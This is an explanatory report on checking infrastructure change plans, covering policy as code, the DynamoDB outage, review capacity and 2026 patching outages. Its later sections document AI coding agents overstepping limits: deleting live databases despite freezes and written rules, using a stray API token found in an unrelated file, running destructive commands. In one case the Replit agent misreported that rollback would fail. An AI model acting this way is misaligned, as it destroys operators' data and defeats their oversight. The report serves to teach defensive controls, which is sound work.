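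An engineer can catch most of these errors by predicting the totals before looking at the plan. Someone who has only added a label to one server should expect "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". None of the three bad plans in the table has those totals.

### Checks that do not depend on a reader

A tired reviewer can miss one `-/+` among 200 harmless changes. Policy as code avoids this because the rules are written as a program that tests every plan. Two common tools are Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, and the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA). Terraform can export a plan as JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. Scalr's *opa series part 3 how to analyze the json plan* shows that a replacement appears in the JSON as two actions, "delete" and "create". A rule that refuses any plan whose actions on a database include "delete" would therefore stop the shop's encryption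 change, but a rule that matches only when "delete" is the sole action would miss it.

Policies can also score a plan as a whole. In an example from Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing*, deleting an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) scores 100, creating one scores 10 and modifying one scores 1. The policy approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30 and nothing affects access permissions. Two new groups pass, but three new groups or a single deletion need further approval. This would catch some plans made with a missing state file, because those plans create many resources. However, setting a group's size to zero removes all its servers but scores only 1, because it counts as a modification.

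Open Policy Agent suggests using such tests to approve routine changes and save reviewers time. But the tests can check only what the plan contains. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* advises confirming that the exported plan contains the values a policy needs before writing the policy. If the address in a firewall rule is still unknown, the policy must either refuse the rule or accept it without checking the address.

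A policy also has to be binding. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, has advisory policies, which only produce a warning, and mandatory ones, which stop the run. According to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*, users can override a "soft-mandatory" failure but not a "hard-mandatory" one. However, *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* says that under an option called policy evaluations, anyone with the right permission can override both. HashiCorp now recommends a newer framework, Terraform policy, over Sentinel and OPA. *Compare policy frameworks* notes that it can run checks at several stages, including after the apply step, when no unknown values remain.

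Deletion protection is a narrower safeguard. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy a particular resource. But the setting is part of that resource's configuration, so if someone removes a database from the configuration, this also removes the protection, and Terraform plans to delete the database. AWS's own deletion protection is stored with the database and blocks deletion requests from any source.

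| Situation | Policy against deleting databases | `prevent_destroy` | AWS deletion protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new setting forces a replacement | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone removes the database from the configuration | Stops it | No protection | Stops it |
| Terraform uses production's state file with the test site's configuration | Stops it | No protection | Stops it |
| Someone deletes the database by hand, without Terraform | Not involved | Not involved | Stops it |
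| The state file is missing, so Terraform plans duplicates | No deletion to find | No deletion to find | No deletion to refuse |

AWS's protection covers the most cases, but it refuses individual requests while Terraform is applying the plan, perhaps after other actions have finished. A policy rejects the whole plan before anything happens. As Grigorev acknowledges, anyone with sufficient permission can also turn AWS's protection off. An AI agent that can edit a database's settings may be able to turn it off as one step of its plan, so the permission to remove protection should belong to a different account from the one that applies plans. *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) similarly recommends read-only access for planning and short-lived write access for applying, along with backups that remain if the database is deleted. Agunbiade's employer sells tools for this,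 but the advice is sound without them.

### DynamoDB: an old plan over a new one

On 19 October 2025, an automated system at Amazon that wrote plans and then applied them deleted the live internet addresses of DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes the system's two kinds of component. The Planner monitored the machines that spread requests over DynamoDB's servers, called load balancers, and regularly wrote a new plan for how much traffic each load balancer should get. Three Enactors, each in a separate availability zone, applied the plans by updating DNS records for endpoints, the names through which customers reach the service.

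Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the endpoints one by one. If another Enactor was updating the same endpoint, it waited and tried again. This normally took little time, but that night it went wrong in the following order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, started work and met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
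3. A second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now live. This removed every address for the main endpoint.

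The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS records as the source after 50 minutes and restored them after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The wider disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, relied on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 had to re-register so many machines that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This resembles the metastable failures described earlier, and engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the servers that managed the queue. Virtual servers already running were not affected, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon.

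AWS does not report an error in any of the plans. A reviewer who had read the first Enactor's plan before the Enactor started would probably have found nothing wrong. Having three Enactors protected the system against the loss of one but also let two work on the same records at once. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised that, before turning them back on, it would fix the flaw and add protections against incorrect plans.

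### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is true, but it is no longer true by the time the program acts. The delay between a person's approval and the apply step can be days, which is probably far longer than the delay between the Enactor's check and its action.

Suppose that something a plan relies on changes once a day on average, at random times. The formula used earlier for delayed faults gives a 0.7% chance of at least one such change if the gap between approving and applying the plan is ten minutes, 28% if it is eight hours and 86% if it is two days. Applying plans soon after approval therefore greatly reduces the risk, but only a gap of zero removes it.

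A lock can help close the gap between planning and applying. When an engineer applies a configuration without a saved plan, Terraform locks the state file before it makes the plan and holds the lock while it waits for approval. Other Terraform runs have to wait, so this is impractical if approval takes two days. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from changing the resources directly on the cloud provider's website.

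The other way is to make the action conditional. The first Enactor could have sent a request to replace the record only if the live plan was older than its own. If the DNS service had compared the plans and replaced the record in a single indivisible operation, the live plan could not have changed between the two steps, and the service would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up needed a similar condition, to delete a plan only if no endpoint was using it. Each update was already indivisible, but it did not include the check on the plan's age.

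A condition can be too broad. If Terraform rejected a plan after any change anywhere in the company, few plans would still be valid after a two-day review. It is better to test only the facts that the plan depends on. Terraform partly supports this by letting engineers set conditions that must hold before or after it creates a resource. If a condition fails after the resource is created, Terraform does not change anything that depends on it.

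An AI agent's plan may have neither a serial number nor conditions, so its approval can easily still stand after the facts behind it have changed. In the shop's move to a new database, the approver could let the executor take the final step, deleting the old database, only if both databases hold the same number of orders and no program has used the old one for 24 hours. Before checking, the executor should set the old database to refuse new connections and close any open ones, so that no program can start using it again between the check and the deletion.

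## What happens when changes arrive faster than they can be checked?

When changes arrive faster than people and pipelines can check them, operators have to delay them, release them in batches, check each one less carefully or skip some checks. AI has added to the load by writing more code and by finding more security flaws that need fixing. In November 2026, US officials and bank executives blamed several outages on hurried fixes for such flaws, although the public evidence supports only part of that explanation.

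### How much a reviewer or a pipeline can handle

A reviewer at the online shop who spends 24 minutes on each change can review 20 in an eight-hour day. Waits become long well before the reviewer reaches that limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If both vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

where *u* is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. With 15 changes a day, *u* is 75% and the average wait is 72 minutes. With 19 a day, *u* is 95% and the wait is 7.6 hours. With 25 a day, the queue grows by five changes every day and never clears.

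The reviewer can keep up by spending less time on each change, but will then miss more. The number of faulty changes that escape review is

*E* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of changes, *p* is the share that are faulty and *c* is the share of faulty ones that the reviewer catches. Suppose the shop makes 100 changes a month, 5% are faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of those. Two faulty changes escape. If AI tools double the number of changes, and halving the review time cuts the catch rate to 40%, six escape. The number of escaped faults has tripled even though the AI's changes are no worse than the engineers' own.

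A pipeline has a similar limit. Google advises running one canary at a time, so a service whose canary takes a full day can start only one release a day. Shorter canaries help up to a point. The canary that needed 39 minutes to collect 23,500 requests could run about 12 times in an eight-hour day.

### What batching costs

Teams usually get around the limit by releasing several changes together. If each change has a 1% chance of failing, a batch of *k* changes has a 1 − 0.99^*k* chance of containing at least one faulty change. For a batch of 50, that is 39.5%.

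Finding the fault in a failed batch also takes time. Suppose the team rolls back the whole batch and then releases its changes again one by one. The table shows how many one-day releases the team needs, on average, to get through 100 changes.

| Changes per batch | Chance that a batch fails, if 1% of changes are faulty | Releases per 100 changes | Releases per 100 changes, if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
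| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 25 | 43 |
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 18% | 23 | 69 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 41 | 94 |

Medical laboratories use the same calculation when they pool blood samples. At a 1% failure rate, batches of about ten are best, and the pipeline can handle five changes a day. Batches of 50 are slower because so many of them fail. At a 5% failure rate, the pipeline can handle at most just over two changes a day. A team whose changes become less reliable therefore also loses capacity, probably just when it wants to release more.

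Engineers can search for the fault faster by releasing half of a failed batch at a time. This finds a single faulty change among 50 in about six more releases, which still takes about six days with a one-day canary. The method can also mislead them if two changes fail only in combination. Meanwhile, the 49 sound changes are delayed, and if they include security fixes, rolling back the batch has reopened the vulnerabilities they fixed.

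### What AI has done to the number of changes

Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, a roughly eightfold increase (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

Customers receive those fixes in large bundles. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something at a particular company, a company that needed all of them would have had a 16% chance of at least one breakage from 170 fixes and a 75% chance from 1,400. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and few companies use every Microsoft product, but the risk from an update can rise steeply even if the individual fixes are no worse than before.

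Evidence about AI-written code is weaker. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. The survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. In July and August 2026, 81% of them said that in the previous six months their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools.

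That number doesn't show that AI-written code is less reliable. Suppose a company has ten outages in six months, seven of them caused by changes, and AI wrote a fifth of its changes. If the AI-written changes were exactly as reliable as the rest, the chance that AI wrote at least one of the seven changes that caused outages would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. If AI wrote half of the changes, it would be 99%. A more useful survey would compare the failure rate of AI-written changes with that of other changes.

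Leaders surveyed by Undo also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Both results fit the idea that checking code, rather than writing it, now limits the pace. But they are managers' impressions, and Undo benefits from them because it sells debugging tools. Undo also found that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, which is hard to interpret without the figures from before they used AI.

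CloudKitchens' careful inspection of AI-written code had kept *c* high in the formula for escaped faults as *N* rose, but keeping it high gets harder as the AI writes more code.

### The patching outages of November 2026

Several well-known US systems failed within a week in mid-November 2026. Officials have most directly linked the failures at the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) to hurried patches (small updates that fix a flaw).

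On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and payments between Chase and other banks were slow. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) reported in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that the bank blamed a software bug in an on-premises hardware system and said the problem was Chase's alone. They also reported that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working that day. Two days later, Forlini (2026) wrote in *A failure of implementation* that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had also had outages that week. Both accounts could be right if the other banks' problems came later, or if Forlini counted delays in payments to Chase.

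The NSA's internal network for classified messages went down at about the same time and was disrupted for three days. The NSA said only that its systems had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching. The patches were for PHP, a common programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also cites multiple sources for this explanation.

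The claims about AI and haste came mostly from other people. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report in which three people familiar with private talks said bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes to flaws that AI models had found. Stanciuc's own outlet had not verified the report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". The two accounts may not be independent, because Warner's staff could have heard the same briefings as the Sun's sources. A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time AI security patching, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

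| Question | NSA | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator say? | Systems degraded during scheduled maintenance | Chase: a software bug. Bank of America's chief executive: AI security patching |
| Who linked the outage to patches? | Clayton, by name, and several unnamed sources | Moynihan, Warner's office and unnamed sources |
| What is still unconfirmed? | That AI found the PHP flaws, and that staff cut tests short | That a patch introduced Chase's bug, and that haste was to blame |

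The link between the NSA outage and patching is therefore fairly well supported. The link is much weaker for Chase, since a software bug may not have arrived with a patch. Moynihan is in a good position to know what happened at Bank of America, but as an executive he also has a reason to prefer patching as the explanation, because urgent security work sounds better than carelessness.

Other failures that week don't fit the explanation well. Microsoft's email outage came from a fix that it had installed gradually in July, and Microsoft says AI agents were not involved. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that air traffic stopped because of a newly installed router in Arkansas, and that it was not yet clear whether the router was faulty or someone had made a mistake. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*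 (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports both the statement by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, that the incidents had different causes and Clayton's view that many organisations were patching old systems at once. Both can be true because the same pressure to patch can lead to different technical failures.

Even if patches caused all of the bank and NSA outages, the number of patches alone could explain them. Suppose a bank installs 1,000 patches a month and 0.2% of them cause an outage, for a total of two outages. If the bank installs eight times as many patches with the same care, it will have 16. If haste also doubles the failure rate, it will have 32. Separating the two effects would require the bank's own records of outages per patch.

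Barmann, relaying a New York Times interview, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI tools were finding flaws so quickly that the company felt forced to deploy fixes "instantaneously", without the tests it used to run. Barmann also cites the Times reporter Dustin Volz, who said companies used to wait until a weekend night to install patches but now install them midweek. A faulty patch affects more people midweek, but more engineers are at work to repair it. For this reason, AWS blocks deployments outside the hours when engineers are available.

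### Was the haste justified?

Unpatched flaws are dangerous, and attackers have AI tools too. Publishing a fix can increase the risk for anyone who delays installing it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that this is why staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The NSA outage fits the comparison. Losing an internal network for three days was disruptive, but two of Matishak's sources said intelligence work at the agency's affected Georgia site did not suffer, and a breach of classified messages could have done lasting damage.

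A June 2026 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives federal civilian agencies three days to patch the highest-risk flaws, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A typical AWS rollout takes four or five business days, so an agency with a similar pipeline would miss the deadline unless it had a faster process for urgent patches.

How long to test depends on what each extra day is worth. Let *h* be the chance per day that attackers exploit the flaw, *B* the cost of a breach, *O* the cost of an outage and *d* the amount by which another day of testing reduces the chance of an outage. Another day is worthwhile if

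*d* × *O* > *h* × *B*

Suppose an unpatched system has a 0.1% chance each day of a breach that would cost $100 million, so each day of delay in patching costs $100,000 on average. An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that would cost $5 million. If one day of testing cuts that chance to 1%, it saves $200,000 on average and is worth the delay. A second day that cuts it to 0.5% saves only another $25,000, which is less than the delay costs.

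For a flaw that attackers are ten times as likely to exploit, a day's delay costs $1 million, so the bank should not wait that long. But an hour's delay costs about $42,000, and if an hour-long canary halves the 5% risk, it saves $125,000. Urgency can therefore justify dropping a long bake time without justifying removing every stage.

A short canary would also suit the fault Clayton described, because a system's failure to restart after a patch is noticeable almost at once. The canary would have to include each kind of system, though, because a new version of PHP can break one program but not another.

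Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then decline as companies repair their underlying software. If so, temporary staff are a sensible answer. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. But if AI also writes new code with new flaws, the decline may be small. Adding a third to the workforce would also cover little of an eightfold increase in patches unless the bank automated much of the work.

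### Ways to keep up

Smaller changes are easier to review, and their faults are easier to trace. But each change released separately needs its own canary, so splitting changes up works only when the pipeline has spare capacity. A team with a one-day canary and a 1% failure rate does better releasing about ten changes at a time, preferably unrelated ones so that a fault is easy to match to the change that caused it.

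Automated review raises capacity a great deal, but people still have to check its false alarms. Suppose the shop's AI tools produce 400 changes a day, of which 1% are faulty, and its one reviewer can still read only 20. An automated check that catches 80% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would send the reviewer about 23 changes a day, three too many. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of sound changes, it would send about 11. The other 389 would go to production unread, including nearly one faulty change a day that the shop would depend on its canary to catch.

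Requiring extra sign-off to catch faults in AI-written code takes up the time of senior engineers, the scarcest staff. As AI writes more of the code, a rule that covers every AI-assisted change will come to cover nearly all changes. If two senior engineers split the approval of all 400 changes and did nothing else for eight hours, they would have 2.4 minutes for each. If they approved only the 20 changes that could take down the whole shop, they would have 48 minutes for each.

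This is routing by risk, and it can fail, as it did at Rogers, when past successes lower the risk rating of a new kind of change. The route for a security patch should depend on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw and, separately, on how much of the system the patch could break. A dangerous flaw in a shared component scores high on both, so its patch needs a fast route with close observation, as AWS gives its urgent fixes. A patch for a minor flaw can wait for the normal rollout.

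Whoever approves the patch also needs to see what it could affect. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, argued to Forlini that approvers see the AI's recommendation but not the systems the patch could affect. Shah sells AI products and gave no data, but change advisory boards had the same problem when they reviewed written change requests.

Better warning from suppliers could help customers schedule their own work. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the administration would ask companies to share more about big patches before they take effect. A bank that knew a large update was coming could avoid making other changes that night. Suppliers would have to be careful about what they disclosed, since a description of the flaw could help attackers before the fix was ready.

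Operators can also limit the supply of changes, which is easier with an AI agent than with a department of engineers. If an agent can write 500 plans a day but the team can check only 20, the team can cap the queue at one day's worth of checking, have the agent rank its proposals by expected benefit, and make it recompute any plan that has waited too long. The agent would then be idle much of the time, but that does far less harm than running an unread plan that deletes a database. Security fixes are the exception, because attackers can exploit a vulnerability while its fix waits in the queue.

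## What has gone wrong when AI agents changed live systems?

In the best-documented incidents, an AI agent deleted a database or a whole environment because it had more permissions on the live system than its task required. In most cases nobody had reviewed a plan, either because the agent acted without asking or because its operator had turned off the approval prompts. Few of these incidents were therefore failures of plan review.

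### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Replit sells a platform where an AI agent builds and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent still deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune.

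The only gate was the freeze, which seems to have been just an instruction to the agent. No enforced block, such as the one AWS's pipelines apply outside working hours, kept the agent from reaching the database.

The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data by hand. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations afterwards, and the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

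Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separation is the strongest safeguard of the three, because an agent with access only to a development copy cannot delete live data even if it ignores its instructions.

### Amazon: two explanations of one deletion

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not yet require peer review.

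Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

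The Financial Times's account of why the deletion happened is mostly compatible with Amazon's account of why it was possible. Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same with those permissions. That is true, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) criticises Amazon for blaming its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI tools.

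Neither side has said whether anyone saw the deletion in a plan before it ran, or how engineers restored the service. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

A later case at Amazon's online shop shows that keeping the agent away from the live system is not enough. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week of March 2026. Amazon says only one involved AI tools, and that a flaw in its systems let an engineer's mistake spread too far. The engineer, who was both the evaluator and the executor, had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old internal wiki.

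### DataTalks.Club: a destroy command that nobody previewed

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community offering free courses on data and machine learning, and teaches Terraform there. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing the project would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

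The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls seeing about 100 resources to create, when five or six would have been normal. But the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it began applying the plan before he could stop it.

The clean-up then went wrong in four steps:

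1. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and to show a list first.
2. Grigorev copied over an archive containing the production state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder.
3. The agent suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time.
4. Grigorev agreed, not knowing that the state file had changed.

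Three gates could have stopped this. Claude Code's permission prompts were off, the agent ran Terraform with automatic approval, and the list Grigorev had asked for covered only the earlier deletions. The description Grigorev approved, "destroy the duplicates", was no longer accurate. A fresh preview would have listed the production database, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, would probably have noticed it.

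The deletion also removed the database's automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that customers cannot see and restored it 24 hours later. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. To get help quickly, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a stray token

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

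The agent searched for an API token, a key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. It took the agent one request and nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

Cursor's rules and the project's rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked, but these were text instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them. Railway enforced a 48-hour delay before a deletion became final, but only for deletions made through the dashboard. The agent used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately. The harmful configuration changes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also went through channels that the existing gates did not cover.

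Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account, but Railway's Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that the set-up process did not make the choice clear. Either way, this token could do far more than its purpose required.

Crane published the account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The widely shared first version of the story therefore overstates the permanent loss.

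### Later cases in 2026

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems. The agent destroyed the database and admitted its mistake, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and had given it the live database to use as the "shadow" database, which the tool can wipe and rebuild.

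The command reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the old files used for rebuilding did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. Little was at stake because it was a personal project. But "diff" sounds like a command that changes nothing, so someone who saw it in a permission prompt might well have approved it.

This agent stopped after its mistake, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. Railway offered no data for that generalisation, but one case does not refute it.

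In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* both present the deletion as reported, not confirmed, so their coverage is weaker evidence than the operators' own accounts.

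Even an agent with a built-in review step may not be safe. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent deleted the database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Railway's public thread doesn't explain the deletion, and the customer might have approved the change without noticing that it included one.

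### Bad plans, unread plans and no plan

The table compares the five cases with the most detail.

| Case | Gate that existed | How the action got past it | What was missing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A declared freeze | The agent did not follow it | Separate live and development databases | Lemkin restored the data by hand |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Kiro's default request for authorisation | The engineer's role had too much access | Mandatory peer review | Not described; 13 hours in the press account |
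| DataTalks.Club | Permission prompts and Terraform's confirmation | Both were off, and the owner agreed to a summary | A preview of what would be destroyed | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Written rules, and a delay on dashboard deletions | The agent used a stray token on an older interface | A narrow token and a delay on every route | Railway recovered the data |
| Live database wiped through Prisma | None described | The developer had given broad permission | A separate test database | Partial, from backups and other sources |

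In three of the five cases (Replit, PocketOS and Prisma), the agent acted outside any approved plan. In the DataTalks.Club case, the owner approved the agent's plan without reading it. The Cost Explorer deletion followed a bad plan if the press account is right, but nobody outside Amazon knows whether an engineer read the plan. The clearest example of a person considering an agent's proposal and wrongly accepting it comes from Amazon's shop, where the agent gave advice from an old wiki but changed nothing itself.

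These incidents therefore provide a lot of evidence about missing gates but little about how many bad plans a careful evaluator would catch. An executor limited to approved steps would have prevented most of them, but only if the agent had no other way to act. At PocketOS, the agent could have used the stray token to bypass the executor.

A larger sample also points to weak approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, with slight overlap, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

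### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Neither figure includes prompts that users have turned off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

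As with change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone does not show careless review. Inserting a request that people should refuse is a better test. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is low, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make this gate reliable.

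Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model that screens each action) replaces the person clicking through prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

The study probably underestimates careful engineers, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The 89% figure comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, whereas real cases are often ambiguous. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

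In most of those misses, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Grigorev made a similar mistake at DataTalks.Club by letting permission to remove duplicates extend to a much broader command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which other automated permission systems also missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

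The classifier also raised false alarms, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, it would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. That is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task, and the tool goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row.

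People review plans more critically than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of permission requests. Plans come up less often and explain the purpose of the work, while most products' permission prompts show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but they may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or solves the wrong problem, not because it is dangerous. Nobody has published the share of dangerous plans that users catch.

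Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the view that repeated approval is mostly habit. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts because of fatigue and deadlines. So 200 approvals of a command are not evidence that the user trusts it. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a long task, but a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves the user too little time to step in.

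### Controls adopted afterwards

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform. They may help write a plan, but Grigorev reads it and runs the commands. Grigorev also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that neither the database nor Terraform controls. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

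Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including deletions of backups, no matter how they are requested. Railway (2026) says this prevents an agent or a runaway script from destroying data with a single request. But the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before staff return on Monday.

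The next table judges, with hindsight, which controls would have prevented the loss in each case.

| Case | Agent plans, person applies | Narrow credentials | Deletion protection or delay | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because the agent deleted data inside the database | Faster recovery |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Yes, if the person questioned the deletion | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
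| DataTalks.Club | Yes, with a preview | Partly, because the task needed broad access | Yes, for the database | Faster recovery |
| PocketOS | Only with the token out of reach | Yes | Yes | Faster recovery |
| Prisma case | Only if the person knew the command could wipe data | Yes | No, because the database itself remained | Fuller recovery |

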